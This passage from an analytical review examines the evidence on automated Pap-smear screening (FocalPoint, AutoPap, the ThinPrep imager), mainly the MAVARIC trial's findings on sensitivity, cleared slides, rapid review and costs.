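This study is better evidence than a re-reading of the old slides because it used biopsy-confirmed disease at a later test as the standard. But the AutoPap group combined women whose slides the machine had cleared with women whose slides people had read, which could hide a higher risk among the first group. If 2 in 1,000 returning women had CIN2+, there would be about 43 cases in the AutoPap group and 18 in the manual group. If a fifth of the AutoPap women had cleared slides, they would account for about nine of the 43. Doubling their risk would raise the total to 52, or 2.4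 per 1,000. A study of this size could not reliably distinguish that from the 2.0 per 1,000 in the manual group.

The method used for the second smear did not depend on the method used for the first. This kept the comparison fair, but AutoPap would have read both smears from some women. If a lesion shed cells that AutoPap consistently scored as harmless, it could have cleared both smears.

### What happened to the women in Wales

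Welsh researchers followed women with cleared slides as a separate group. Nuttall, Hillier and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology*, compared 8,130 cleared slides with 93,473 that people had read as negative. Nuttall's thesis slides give the number of women later found to have disease:

| Outcome | Cleared slides | Manually read negatives |
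|---|---:|---:|
| CIN2+ within two years | 9 (0.11%) | 208 (0.22%) |
| CIN2+ within three years | 19 (0.23%) | 366 (0.39%) |
| Cancer within three years | 2 (0.025%) | 21 (0.022%) |

The differences in CIN2+ were statistically significant, and Nuttall and colleagues concluded that a cleared result had a higher negative predictive potential than a manual one. This is good evidence that a woman with a cleared slide was at low risk, but weaker evidence that the machine read slides better than people did, because the study compared the fifth of slides the machine rated safest with all the slides people had called negative. People might have done just as well if asked to pick the fifth they were surest were negative.

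More importantly, a person had also checked the cleared slides. The study included only slides that were negative on this quality-control check, so it could not show what would have happened if laboratories had archived the slides unseen.

The Welsh work gave good reason to follow up cleared slides. In its first phase, only one of 2,842 cleared slides was high-grade. In the second, staff found 11 high-grade slides among those cleared, sometimes two or three in a single run. If the machine cleared about a fifth of the 16,932 slides examined, the rate was roughly nine times that of the first phase. Biopsies confirmed CIN3 in seven of the women and CIN2 in two. Nuttall writes that the episode severely undermined confidence in the technology.

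The investigators found that FocalPoint was working to specification. Its operators had calibrated it once, on only 250 slides, and used that calibration for all four laboratories. Two of the laboratories then received more high-grade slides than usual. When staff rescanned the affected batches with the clearing threshold set to zero, the machine directed readers to fields containing abnormal cells. It could therefore locate the cells, but it had scored the slides too low to send them for review.

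Nuttall blamed the rise in disease, which he thought had overloaded the ranking. But with a fixed score threshold, more disease shouldn't by itself increase the proportion of abnormal slides that get through. So another possible cause is that the calibration didn't suit each laboratory's slides. The manufacturer responded by requiring 1,000 slides for the initial calibration and continuing checks afterward, which became part of the English procedure.

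The abnormal slides had features that a person screening quickly would also find difficult. Some contained dense tissue fragments, and others had small, single abnormal cells, which Nuttall calls the "litigation" type. A rapid check that catches 11 such slides may well miss others, which is another reason to keep following the women.

### How large a study needs to be

Serious misses on cleared slides are rare, so a small study can easily find none. If researchers find no misses among *n* slides, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For Alasio's 2,912 cleared slides, that limit is about 1 in 970, even if the checking was perfect.

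To rule out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 cleared slides with no misses. If the machine clears a fifth of all slides, the laboratory would have to scan 150,000. Every woman with a cleared slide would also need a reliable test for disease, because a woman with no result can't be counted as disease-free. Bulgaresi's study was nearly large enough, but for most of the women the only follow-up was a second look at the slide.

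A study can estimate the share of disease that FocalPoint clears only if it includes enough women with disease. To show that FocalPoint clears less than 1% of high-grade slides, researchers would need about 300 high-grade slides, none of them cleared. At the rate of high-grade slides in Geneva, they would need to screen about 55,000 slides to find 300, more than six times the number in the study.

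Comparing results at the next screen also requires large numbers of women. Suppose 0.39% of women in both groups develop CIN2+ within three years, as in the Welsh manual group. To rule out a 25% higher rate after a cleared slide, each group would need about 155 cases, or about 40,000 women. The Welsh study found a significant difference with only 19 cases in the cleared group because the difference was large.

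Cancer is the most important outcome and the hardest to study. Two cancers occurred among the 8,130 Welsh women with cleared slides, about the number expected at the manual group's rate. With so few cases, chance could have produced this result even if the true rate were nearly four times as high.

### Women who had received pelvic radiotherapy

Most of these studies used ordinary screening slides. Slides from women who have had radiotherapy are harder for a machine to classify by appearance, because the treatment can give normal cells bizarre shapes that persist for years. Stein, Fregnani and colleagues (2015), in *Cervicovaginal cytology in patients undergoing pelvic radiotherapy using the Focalpoint system*, studied 378 samples from women who had received pelvic radiotherapy and 8,967 from women who had not. Cytotechnologists at a Brazilian cancer hospital read the slides by hand, then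 read them again with FocalPoint's guidance about a year later, without seeing any clinical information.

The researchers measured agreement between the readings with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For HSIL or worse, kappa was 0.57 in women who had had radiotherapy and 0.67 in the others. With so few irradiated women, the difference could easily be due to chance.

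Agreement between the manual and guided readings doesn't show which was right, but biopsies help a little. In the radiotherapy group, manual readings were abnormal in 16 women with CIN2+ and guided readings in 20. In the other women, the numbers were 131 and 126. These results don't suggest that guidance caused many extra misses, but lesions that both readings missed would usually not have led to a biopsy.

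Stein and colleagues did not report separate results for cleared slides, so it is unclear from their study whether clearing them would be safe after radiotherapy. The American label would probably have excluded many of the irradiated women as high risk. Manual readers found abnormalities in 13.5% of them, compared with 4.2% of the other women. Odd-looking cells should also tend to raise a slide's score, so extra reviews seem a more likely problem than wrongly cleared slides.

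### Whether clearing slides saved money

Even if clearing slides was safe, a laboratory had to recover the cost of the machine. Confortini and colleagues thought that comparisons of AutoPap and manual reading should focus mainly on cost, because the two methods had similar sensitivity. According to Kitchener and colleagues, Confortini's group estimated that AutoPap would cost about as much as manual reading only if a laboratory processed 60,000 slides a year and the machine cleared 30% of them.

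The estimate's 30% rate was optimistic, since it was above the American ceiling of 25% and far above the 16.9% that AutoPap cleared in Florence. A laboratory with 60,000 slides a year would archive about 10,100 of them at the Florence rate, compared with 18,000 at 30%.

A later Italian assessment found a similar threshold. Della Palma, Moresco and Giorgi Rossi (2012), in *Health technology assessment report*, calculated that computer-assisted reading of conventional smears could save money only above 49,000 slides a year, and only if each reader's output rose about threefold, to more than 20,000 slides a year. If each reader handled 15,000 or fewer, the machine could not pay for itself at any volume. The calculations assumed that computer-assisted and manual reading were equally accurate, so they included no cost for extra missed lesions.

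With liquid-based slides, they expected computer assistance only to raise costs, because people already read these slides faster than conventional smears and the machine could save less time. The Welsh figures, also for liquid-based slides, are consistent with this. Nuttall estimated that using FocalPoint to clear slides and guide rapid checks would save £304,780 a year in staff time, or £412,058 if it replaced overtime, while the contract for the machine cost £420,000. The stronger argument for the machine was a shortage of staff. Nuttall reports that several British laboratories could not have kept up screening without clearing slides.

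Italian cytologists came to accept computer assistance after some initial distrust, but Della Palma and colleagues still found resistance to "no further review". They suggested checking a woman's previous slides and clinical data to make cytologists and clinicians more confident. This could also identify a high-risk woman whose current slide the machine had classified as normal.

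## MAVARIC: guided reading against manual reading

A 2005 review by Willis and colleagues called for rigorous research on automated reading that was independent of the manufacturers. MAVARIC (Manual Assessment Versus Automated Reading In Cytology), funded by Britain's National Institute for Health Research, came closest to providing it. Kitchener and colleagues had staff at the Manchester Cytology Centre read the same liquid-based slides both manually and with automation, and used tissue results to judge which method found more disease. The manufacturers trained the readers but had no part in running the trial or analyzing the results.

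### Randomizing practices, then slides

The trial collected samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester between March 2006 and February 2009. A doctor's practice can't easily use two kinds of sample vial, so the researchers first randomized whole practices and clinics to ThinPrep or SurePath, balancing the groups for local deprivation. ThinPrep slides went through the ThinPrep Imaging System and SurePath slides through the FocalPoint Guided Screener.

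The researchers then randomized individual slides. After 429 exclusions, mostly samples from women who had had hysterectomies, 24,566 slides had a manual reading only and 48,271 had both a guided and a manual reading (the paired arm).

The first randomization went less smoothly than the second because some practices had contracts for the other brand and others joined later without being randomized. Only 58% of the samples came from practices using their assigned brand. This weakens the comparison between the two machines, but not the one between guided and manual reading, because each slide in the paired arm was read both ways.

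In the paired arm, the guided reading came first, and a second person then gave each negative slide a rapid review. Each slide then went through the laboratory's normal manual process, which also ended with a rapid review of negatives. The guided result therefore includes a quick human look at the whole slide. FocalPoint's "no further review" slides skipped the guided reading and went to rapid review.

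Senior staff checked suspicious slides from either reading, and the worse of the two final results determined the woman's care. The machine couldn't process 1,721 slides (3.6%), so the researchers used the manual result for both methods. This slightly favors guided reading, since the two methods could not disagree on those slides.

### Keeping the manual readers blind

A cytoscreener who knew that a colleague had already read a slide might read it differently. The manual-only slides helped prevent this because they went through the same workflow as the paired slides, and the manual readers couldn't tell the two apart.

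Several smaller precautions supported this. Cytoscreeners normally mark abnormal cells on the glass with a pen, so the researchers removed the pen from the ThinPrep review microscopes. The trial coordinator collected the guided results before returning the slides to the routine work in numerical order. The ThinPrep imager needs a darker stain than usual, which would have made the trial slides recognisable, so the laboratory used that stain on all its ThinPrep slides.

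The precautions seem to have worked. Among routine samples, manual readers called 5.48% of adequate slides abnormal in the paired arm and 5.52% in the manual-only arm.

### From an abnormal slide to a tissue result

The main endpoint was CIN2+ confirmed on tissue, because English clinics treat women at this level. If the trial had counted abnormal slides instead, a method could have scored better by classifying more slides as abnormal, whether or not the women had disease.

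A reading counted as positive if it would send the woman to colposcopy, which required a high-grade result or a low-grade result with a positive HPV test. The usual alternative to HPV testing was to ask women with low-grade results to return for another smear. Some would not have returned, and the trial would have lost their cases. Among low-grade slides with a valid HPV result, 63% were HPV-positive.

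The pathologists who examined the tissue knew the cytology grade but not the trial arm or the brand of slide. The researchers calculated that they needed about 630 cases of CIN2+ in the paired arm, and they found 707.

### The main result

| Reading that was positive | CIN2+ | CIN3+ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 577 | 340 |
| Manual only | 83 | 39 |
| Guided only | 31 | 21 |
| Neither | 16 | 4 |

Manual reading detected 577 + 83 = 660 cases of CIN2+, and guided reading detected 577 + 31 = 608. The relative sensitivity of guided reading was therefore 608/660, or 0.92. For CIN3+ it was 361/379, or 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 0.99.

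In their executive summary, Kitchener and colleagues give the interval for CIN2+ as 0.85 to 0.95, but the main results table has 0.89 to 0.95. The table is right. The trial's formula divides and multiplies the relative sensitivity by a factor that depends on the 114 cases found by only one method:

exp(1.96 × √(114 / (608 × 660))) ≈ 1.034

Dividing 0.921 by 1.034 gives 0.89, and multiplying gives 0.95.

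If the two methods were equally good, those 114 cases should have split about evenly. A split as uneven as 83 to 31 would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 trials.

The 16 cases in the bottom row were found because the women had colposcopy for another reason, such as a doctor's suspicion or follow-up of an earlier abnormality. Most women with two negative readings had no colposcopy, so the trial could not count all the cases that both methods missed.

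To estimate the loss in absolute terms, Kitchener and colleagues assumed that manual reading detects 79% of cases, a figure from a pooled analysis of other studies. Under that assumption, the 8% relative loss is 6.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 3.8 to 8.6 points. They had decided in advance that a loss of five points or more would be too large. Guided reading was therefore almost certainly less sensitive, but it is less certain that the loss reached five points.

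The net loss was 52 cases among 48,271 slides, or about one in 930. Of these, 34 were CIN2 and 18 were CIN3+.

Guided reading had slightly higher specificity. It correctly gave a negative result to 97.3% of women without CIN2+, compared with 96.8% for manual reading, a ratio of 1.006. Manual reading found 52 more cases but also produced 260 more false positives, or five for each extra case. Kitchener and colleagues thought this trade-off worthwhile because the English program already accepted a similar yield when it sent women with low-grade slides and HPV to colposcopy.

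Manual readers also called more slides low-grade (5.5% against 4.2%). The HPV tests suggest that this was not just because they were quicker to call a slide abnormal. The laboratory tested 731 women whose guided result was negative, most of them because their manual reading was abnormal. About 44% had HPV, compared with the roughly 15% expected among Manchester women with normal slides, so many of their slides were probably abnormal. Manual readers made the same kind of mistake, but less often. Of the women tested, 289 had a negative manual result, and 46% of them had HPV.

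### Cells that readers saw and misjudged

Two pathologists and the trial coordinator re-examined the fields the machine had selected on 61 of the 83 slides from cases that only manual reading had caught. They wanted to find out whether the machine had failed to show the abnormal cells (location errors) or the reader had misjudged them (interpretation errors). Technical problems prevented the review of another 16 slides, and six reviews were still outstanding.

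| Manual result | Shown but misjudged | Not shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-grade, HPV-positive | 29 | 12 |
| High-grade | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 15 |

Three-quarters of the misses were interpretation errors. Of the 15 location errors, six were on slides that FocalPoint had cleared, so the guided reader had no fields to look at.

If the other 22 slides had the same mix of errors, showing the reader every abnormality the software missed would have recovered at most about 20 cases and raised the relative sensitivity from 0.92 to 0.95. Correctly judging the cells the software did show would have recovered about 63 and made guided reading slightly more sensitive than manual reading. Better software for choosing fields would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem.

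The review may somewhat overstate interpretation errors. The reviewers didn't know the earlier results, and the researchers mixed in ten slides that were positive by both methods, but those ten also came from women with CIN2+. Reviewers who knew that every woman had disease would have had good reason to take an odd-looking cell seriously. Including slides from healthy women would have made the test fairer.

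The reviewers then looked for the causes of 39 of the interpretation errors. Nine slides had few cells in the selected fields, and six had dark, crowded clumps. In seven cases, the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field. A cell's position in the field matters less in manual reading, because cytoscreeners overlap their fields as they cross the slide, and a cell at the edge of one view appears nearer the middle of the next. Guided readers also have less of the slide to compare a doubtful cell with. For nine slides, all ThinPrep, the reviewers found no explanation.

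Halford and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Australia. Of 37 abnormal slides missed with the ThinPrep imager, 31 had abnormal cells in the fields it selected, but most of these had them in only five of the 22 fields. In Cytyc's own test on 50 abnormal slides, an average of 18.9 fields contained abnormal cells. Company tests on plainly abnormal slides may therefore have made the reader's task look easier than it was.

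### Results for each machine

Neither machine clearly outperformed the other. These are the results for routine samples from women aged 25 to 64:

| Machine | CIN2+ found by manual reading only | CIN2+ found by guided reading only | Relative sensitivity, CIN2+ (95% interval) | Relative sensitivity, CIN3+ (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FocalPoint | 31 | 11 | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.96) | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.99) |
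| ThinPrep imager | 28 | 11 | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.91 to 1.03) |

The largest gap is for CIN3+. Of the cases that manual reading found, guided reading missed 18 with FocalPoint and 10 with ThinPrep. Kitchener and colleagues write in one passage that ThinPrep missed more, but their table shows the reverse. Chance could explain the difference between the machines, and the researchers did not plan a trial large enough to compare them.

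### How much faster guided reading was

Near the end of the trial, when cytoscreeners had used the machines for almost three years, the researchers measured reading speed in two ways. Cytoscreeners timed individual slides with stopwatches and kept daily records for five or six weeks while using only one method at a time.

| Measure | FocalPoint | Manual, SurePath | ThinPrep imager | Manual, ThinPrep |
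|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minutes per slide, stopwatch | 1.64 | 5.34 | 1.27 | 5.36 |
| Minutes per slide, daily records | 3.01 | 6.37 | 3.18 | 7.04 |
| Slides per day | 75 | 42 | 66 | 40 |
| Slides per year | 16,063 | 9,028 | 14,246 | 8,511 |

Guided reading was three to four times as fast as manual reading when timed by stopwatch, and about twice as fast in the daily records, which include pauses and paperwork. The number of slides read in a day rose by only 60% to 80%, because quicker first readings left the cytoscreeners with more rapid reviews to do. Based on these figures, a laboratory that reads 80,000 slides a year would need six full-time cytoscreeners instead of eight or nine.

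With the ThinPrep imager, the Manchester cytoscreeners read a third of the 200 guided slides a day that the FDA had originally allowed. High quotas therefore can't explain the missed cases, although a reader can still rush an individual slide.

### Near-equal costs

The machines saved staff time but cost more to run. Preparing a slide cost an average of £3.85 with guided reading and £2.97 without it. Using the daily records, the total laboratory cost was £5.31 to £5.60 per slide for guided reading and £5.60 to £5.78 for manual reading. The researchers then added the cost of taking samples, HPV tests, colposcopy and treatment:

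| | Guided | Manual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost per woman screened | £35.60 | £37.48 |
| CIN2+ cases found per 1,000 women | 12.31 | 13.21 |
| Cost per CIN2+ case found | £2,892 | £2,838 |
| Cost per CIN3+ case found | £4,762 | £4,775 |

The two methods cost almost the same per case found, but a health service choosing between them also needs to know the cost of each extra case. Manual reading cost £1,880 more per 1,000 women and found 0.9 more cases of CIN2+, or about £2,100 per extra case.

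That figure is uncertain. Kitchener and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that manual reading would be good value if the health service was willing to pay £5,000 per additional case. The chance ranged from about 25% to 97% depending on the price of the equipment. The manufacturers supplied only indicative prices, and the calculation assumed machines running at full capacity, which would have required more slides than English laboratories typically handled.

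The researchers also modeled lifetime outcomes for 10,000 women. With manual reading, 69 would develop cervical cancer and 12 would die of it, compared with 72 and 13 with guided reading. Manual reading cost £27,863 for each year of life it saved, within the £20,000 to £30,000 range in which NICE, Britain's guidance body, could decide either way on cost grounds.

However, guided reading did better when the model also counted quality of life. It was cheaper and gained 15.83 quality-adjusted life-years per 10,000 women, because fewer women had unnecessary colposcopy and treatment. This is the trial's best argument for guided reading, and the result held whenever the researchers varied their assumptions. But it depends on how much distress a false alarm causes and for how long. The trial did not measure this, so the researchers used estimates from other countries and assumed the effect lasted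 six months. They advised treating the result with extreme caution and cited British studies in which women preferred a more sensitive test even if it caused more false alarms.

### What the cytoscreeners thought

All five cytoscreeners doing guided reading near the end of the trial answered a questionnaire. Four preferred manual reading and one had no preference. All five strongly agreed that guided reading was more monotonous, and most found it harder to concentrate.

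They liked the ThinPrep microscope least. All five reported physical discomfort with it, including back pain, eye strain and motion sickness as the stage moved the slide during a full review. Hologic later modified the microscope, but the trial did not use the new version.

Five people are too few to represent the profession, but their readings produced the main result. If they were bored or uncomfortable, that could help explain why they overlooked cells in front of them.

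### Objections to the result

All the readings took place in one laboratory, and a few people did the guided ones. The confidence interval accounts for chance in which slides entered the trial, but not for the possibility that other readers would have done better or worse. Kitchener and colleagues replied that Manchester was in the middle of the English range in how often it reported abnormalities and how often tissue confirmed its high-grade results. This suggests that the laboratory was typical at manual reading, but it is weaker evidence that its guided readers were typical.

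The Scottish evaluation of the ThinPrep imager randomly assigned around 110,000 samples in total to guided or manual reading. Kitchener and colleagues report that readers gave high-grade results on 1.45% of guided slides and 1.38% of manual ones. The Scottish researchers concluded that guided reading was safe and more efficient.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. The Scottish trial counted abnormal slides without checking them against tissue, and each slide was read by only one method. Judging by its reported p-value of 0.512, the true difference could have been anywhere from about 10% fewer high-grade results with guided reading to 20% more, a range that includes an 8% loss.

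MAVARIC's results show that comparing separate groups can be unreliable. The paired arm found CIN2+ in 1.46% of samples and the manual-only arm in 1.62%, even though guided reading added 31 cases in the paired arm that manual reading had missed. Chance could explain the paired arm's lower rate, as could the larger share of colposcopy-clinic samples in the manual-only arm.

Guided reading may also have looked poor because British manual reading, with its limited hours and rapid reviews, was so good. There were hints in the ThinPrep approval study that the imager mainly helps weaker readers, so a laboratory with less careful manual reading might do no worse after switching. British manual reading was still the right comparison for England, since guided reading would have replaced it.

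The guided readers were new to the machines. The FocalPoint trainees called so many abnormal slides negative in their first test that BD gave them another 100 slides, on which they made no such errors. Kitchener and colleagues rejected inexperience as an explanation because disagreements between the two methods were spread evenly over the three years. But the protocol prevented the guided readers from seeing where the manual result had differed from theirs, and one of them asked for this feedback. The steady rate of disagreement shows that experience alone didn't solve the problem, but the readers might have improved if they had been told about their misses.

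The blinding was also effective only for the manual readers. They had to treat every slide as if theirs might be the only full reading, since for a third of the slides it was. Guided readers must have known that someone would later read the whole slide by hand, so a miss was unlikely to harm the woman, and this could have made them less careful. The many interpretation errors are consistent with this, but also with monotony or the difficulty of judging cells from a few fields. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to make the guided reading final for some slides without telling the readers which.

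### The recommendation

Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing guided reading in the English screening program. They accepted that it would greatly increase the number of slides each person could read, but did not think this justified a significant loss of sensitivity, especially when the savings were uncertain. They were willing to reconsider if later evidence resolved the sensitivity problem and showed clearly better value for money. But they thought the program should consider FocalPoint's "no further review" category as a way to save staff time.

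## MAVARIC: what happened to the slides marked for no further review

Every slide that FocalPoint cleared in MAVARIC still had a rapid review and later a full manual reading. The trial could therefore count the cases among the cleared slides separately, which the 1998 approval study could not do.

According to the trial's entry in ISRCTN, a public registry of clinical trials, the researchers planned to judge the category by its negative predictive value, with the manual reading as the standard. The category did well on that measure. Of the 4,459 cleared slides with enough cells to read, 97.8% had a negative final result and four had a high-grade one. But Kitchener and colleagues also had tissue results, which show how much of the detected disease was in women whose slides FocalPoint would have archived.

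### Where the disease ranked

The researchers had rankings for 20,882 SurePath slides. FocalPoint marked 4,569 of them (21.9%) for no further review and sorted the rest into quintiles.

| Category | Slides | CIN2+ cases | Share of all CIN2+ | CIN2+ per 1,000 slides | CIN3+ cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further review | 4,569 | 10 | 3.1% | 2.2 | 4 |
| Quintile 5 | 3,474 | 18 | 5.6% | 5.2 | 10 |
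| Quintile 4 | 3,303 | 18 | 5.6% | 5.4 | 10 |
| Quintile 3 | 3,270 | 29 | 9.0% | 8.9 | 16 |
| Quintile 2 | 3,238 | 41 | 12.8% | 12.7 | 28 |
| Quintile 1 | 3,028 | 205 | 63.9% | 67.7 | 116 |
| Total | 20,882 | 321 | 100% | 15.4 | 184 |

The cleared slides included 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 5.6%) and 2.2% of the CIN3+ cases (0.8% to 5.5%). CIN2+ was about 31 times as common in quintile 1 as among the cleared slides, so the ranking clearly works. But because the estimate for CIN2+ rests on only ten missed cases, the true share of CIN2+ cases that the machine clears could plausibly be as high as one in 18.

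FocalPoint cleared 95 of the 1,210 low-grade slides (7.9%) and four of the 295 high-grade ones (1.4%). At the 1.4% rate, it would clear none of 47 high-grade slides, the number in Geneva's set, about half the time, so the two results are consistent.

Staff in Manchester spent hardly any longer on the most suspicious slides than on lower-ranked ones, though being able to do so was a supposed advantage of ranking. With guided reading, total staff time averaged 3.4 minutes for a slide in quintile 1 and 3.2 minutes for one in quintile 5, even though CIN2+ was 13 times as common in quintile 1.

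### The same share archived at random

If the laboratory had ignored the rankings and archived 21.9% of the slides at random, it would have missed about 70 cases of CIN2+ and 40 of CIN3+. About 98.5% of the archived slides would still have come from women with no detected CIN2+, because 98.5% of all the slides did.

| Slides archived | Share of slides | CIN2+ missed | Share of CIN2+ missed | Negative predictive value |
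|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random selection | 21.9% | about 70 | 21.9% | 98.46% |
| No further review | 21.9% | 10 | 3.1% | 99.78% |
| No further review and quintile 5 | 38.5% | 28 | 8.7% | 99.65% |
| No further review and quintiles 4 and 5 | 54.3% | 46 | 14.3% | 99.59% |

Random archiving would have missed seven times as many cases as FocalPoint, yet its negative predictive value is only 1.3 percentage points lower. This value is just as unhelpful for deciding how many slides to archive. If the laboratory also archived quintiles 4 and 5, it would miss more than four times as many cases, but the value would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. Even if it archived quintile 2, the second most suspicious group, the value would be 98.7%.

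The share of disease missed is a better measure, partly because it can be compared directly with the share of slides cleared. A ranking no better than chance that clears 22% of slides will miss about 22% of cases, whereas FocalPoint missed 3.1%.

The rankings also show why a laboratory might archive only the "no further review" group. Those slides included one case of CIN2+ for every 457 archived. Archiving quintile 5 as well would have missed one more case for every 193 extra slides.

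### Routine samples and the rest

About 83% of the ranked slides came from routine screening. The others included repeat tests after an abnormal result, samples from colposcopy clinics and samples that clinicians took because they had a concern. Kitchener and colleagues report figures for the routine samples separately, so the figures for the other samples can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Routine samples | Other samples |
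|---|---:|---:|
| Slides ranked | 17,231 | 3,651 |
| Slides cleared | 3,740 (21.7%) | 829 (22.7%) |
| CIN2+ cases | 222 | 99 |
| CIN2+ on cleared slides | 2 | 8 |
| Share of CIN2+ cleared (95% interval) | 0.9% (0.2% to 3.2%) | 8.1% (4.2% to 15.1%) |
| CIN3+ cases | 133 | 51 |
| CIN3+ on cleared slides | 1 | 3 |
| Share of CIN3+ cleared (95% interval) | 0.8% (0.1% to 4.1%) | 5.9% (2.0% to 15.9%) |

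If the type of sample made no difference, at least eight of the ten misses would fall in the smaller group only about once in 600 trials. Kitchener and colleagues report in the trial's abstract that clearing only routine slides would have missed less than 1% of CIN2+. That is correct for these slides, but it is based on two missed cases, and the true share could be about 3%.

FocalPoint cleared almost the same share of both groups, although CIN2+ was twice as common in the non-routine group. As a result, about one in 104 of the non-routine cleared slides came from a woman with CIN2+, compared with one in 1,870 of the routine ones. Excluding the non-routine samples would have reduced cleared slides by 18% and missed cases by 80%.

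This is good support for the American label's exclusion of high-risk slides. The later English guide allowed the kinds of samples in which most of the Manchester misses occurred, with a quick human look as the main safeguard.

However, the difference between the two groups may be partly due to who had a colposcopy. Among women with cleared slides, 11% of the non-routine group had a colposcopy referral on record (91 of 829), compared with 0.7% of the routine group (26 of 3,740). Some of the non-routine women were already colposcopy patients, so a doctor could find their disease even if every reading of the slide was negative. A woman in the routine group with the same lesion and the same negative readings would have received a normal result, and the trial would not have counted her.

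The full paired arm shows the same pattern. Of the 16 confirmed CIN2+ cases that both readings missed, only two were in routine samples from women aged 25 to 64. Shared misses seem unlikely to have been that rare in routine screening, so the 0.9% figure probably underestimates all the disease that FocalPoint would clear in routine women, though nobody can say by how much.

### What rapid review caught

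Of the women with cleared slides, 117 had a colposcopy referral, and 89 of them had a result.

| Colposcopy or tissue result | Women | Slide negative on rapid review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal colposcopy | 23 | 20 |
| Biopsy with no CIN or HPV changes | 10 | 10 |
| HPV changes only | 34 | 31 |
| CIN1 | 12 | 12 |
| CIN2 | 6 | 5 |
| CIN3 | 2 | 2 |
| Glandular precancer or adenocarcinoma | 1 | 1 |
| Stage 1a cancer | 1 | 1 |

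Rapid review caught none of the four CIN3+ cases, one of which was an early invasive cancer, and at most one of the six CIN2 cases. That one is doubtful because Kitchener and colleagues' text and table disagree. They write that the worst tissue result among the slides the reviewers flagged was CIN1, but their table lists all 12 CIN1 cases as negative on rapid review and one CIN2 case as not negative.

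Full manual reading did much better. The missed cases that the researchers re-examined included six cleared slides. Manual readers had called three of these high-grade and three low-grade, so the abnormal cells were on the slides and a person could recognize them with enough time.

Reviewing 4,569 slides at about a minute and a half each would take roughly 114 hours. Rapid review or a repeat scan changed the result on 74 slides, 45 of them to inadequate and 29 to some grade of abnormality. Rapid review was also an unreliable check for inadequate samples, since it picked out fewer than half of the 110 cleared slides whose final result was inadequate. If the laboratory had archived all 110 unread, those women would have received a negative result instead of an invitation to repeat the test in three months.

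Rapid review caught one of ten cases, but ten cases are too few to measure its sensitivity precisely, and the true figure could be as high as about 45%. The conditions may also have discouraged careful checking. The reviewers received the first results on a list with the slides, so they could probably tell which slides the machine had cleared. Like the guided readers, they knew that a colleague would later read every slide in full.

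Still, there is good reason to expect rapid review to work badly here because, as in Wales, the few abnormal slides left in the cleared group would tend to be ones that a person screening quickly also finds difficult. A laboratory therefore can't assume that the sensitivity of rapid review measured on ordinary slides will hold for the machine's misses.

### Missing slides and hidden cases

The paired arm of the trial included 23,404 SurePath slides, but 2,522 (10.8%) have no ranking in the results. BD could not recover some of the data from the machine or its backup tapes. FocalPoint also failed to process 728 slides, which a person would have read anyway. These are probably among the 2,522, since none of them appear in the ranking table.

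The unranked slides included 45 cases of CIN2+ and 23 of CIN3+. If FocalPoint had cleared the same share of these cases as of the others, it would have missed one or two more. Another eight misses would raise the share of CIN2+ missed to 4.9%. The quintiles should be about equal in size, but quintile 1 has 446 fewer slides than quintile 5, so the losses may not have been random. Most of the missing cases may therefore have been on slides that would have ranked high, which would make the 3.1% figure slightly too high.

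In one passage, Kitchener and colleagues report 4,910 slides marked for no further review, but their tables add up to 4,569, and they do not explain the difference. The larger number may include slides without full ranking data. The discrepancy makes little difference to the miss rate, because they report four CIN3+ cases with either total.

Missing colposcopy results are a bigger concern. Of the 117 referred women with cleared slides, 28 (24%) did not attend. In the whole paired arm, only about 12% of women due for colposcopy had no result for any reason. If the 28 had CIN2+ as often as the 89 with results, there would be about three more cases.

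The largest uncertainty is disease that every reading missed. If manual reading detects 79% of CIN2+, as the researchers assumed, 59 cases went undetected among women attending routine screening, in addition to the 222 found. FocalPoint might have cleared very few of the slides from these missed cases, or it might have cleared them about as often as any other slide. In the second case, it would have cleared about 13 of the 59, and the share of CIN2+ cleared among women attending routine screening would be about 5% instead of 0.9%.

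A laboratory deciding whether to stop reading cleared slides needs to know how many cases its readers would otherwise have found. The 59 hidden cases don't count toward that number, because the readers missed them too. The trial's evidence on this question is strong, and the ten cases may even overstate the loss, since some were found only because the woman had a colposcopy for another reason. But a woman who wants to know how likely she is to have precancer after a cleared result needs an estimate that includes the hidden cases, which MAVARIC can't provide.

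### What clearing slides would have cost

Kitchener and colleagues also estimated the cost of using FocalPoint's ranking machine on its own, with people reading the uncleared slides manually. They considered this option with and without a rapid review of the cleared slides, and compared both versions with manual reading.

| | Manual reading | FocalPoint with rapid review | FocalPoint without rapid review |
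|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff cost per slide | £2.63 | £1.46 | £1.39 |
| Preparation and equipment per slide | £2.66 | £3.72 | £3.62 |
| Total per slide | £5.29 | £5.18 | £5.01 |
| Total per woman, including follow-up | £36.02 | £34.42 | £34.27 |
| CIN2+ found per 1,000 women | 13.09 | 12.42 | 12.42 |

On these figures, clearing slides saves money but finds slightly less disease. Manual reading would be the better choice if the health service were willing to pay about £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+ found, or £6,000 for each extra case of CIN3+.

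However, the staff costs look wrong. The £1.46 is the same figure the researchers give for the complete FocalPoint system, with guided reading of the uncleared slides. If people read those slides by hand instead, the saving should be much smaller. The first manual reading costs about £1.47 per slide, so skipping it for 21% of slides saves about 31p per slide overall. Dropping the rapid review of cleared slides saves another 9p.

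The machine adds £1.06 to the preparation cost in the version with rapid review and 96p in the version without. At those prices, a laboratory that used FocalPoint only to clear slides would spend roughly 55p to 75p more per slide than one that read everything by hand. The equipment price may also be too high, because it matches one of the prices for a complete guided system. Kitchener and colleagues note that a laboratory clearing slides would not need the guided-reading workstations. But the machine would have to cost less than half as much for laboratory savings to cover it. The Italian and Welsh assessments also found it hard to recover the machine's cost.

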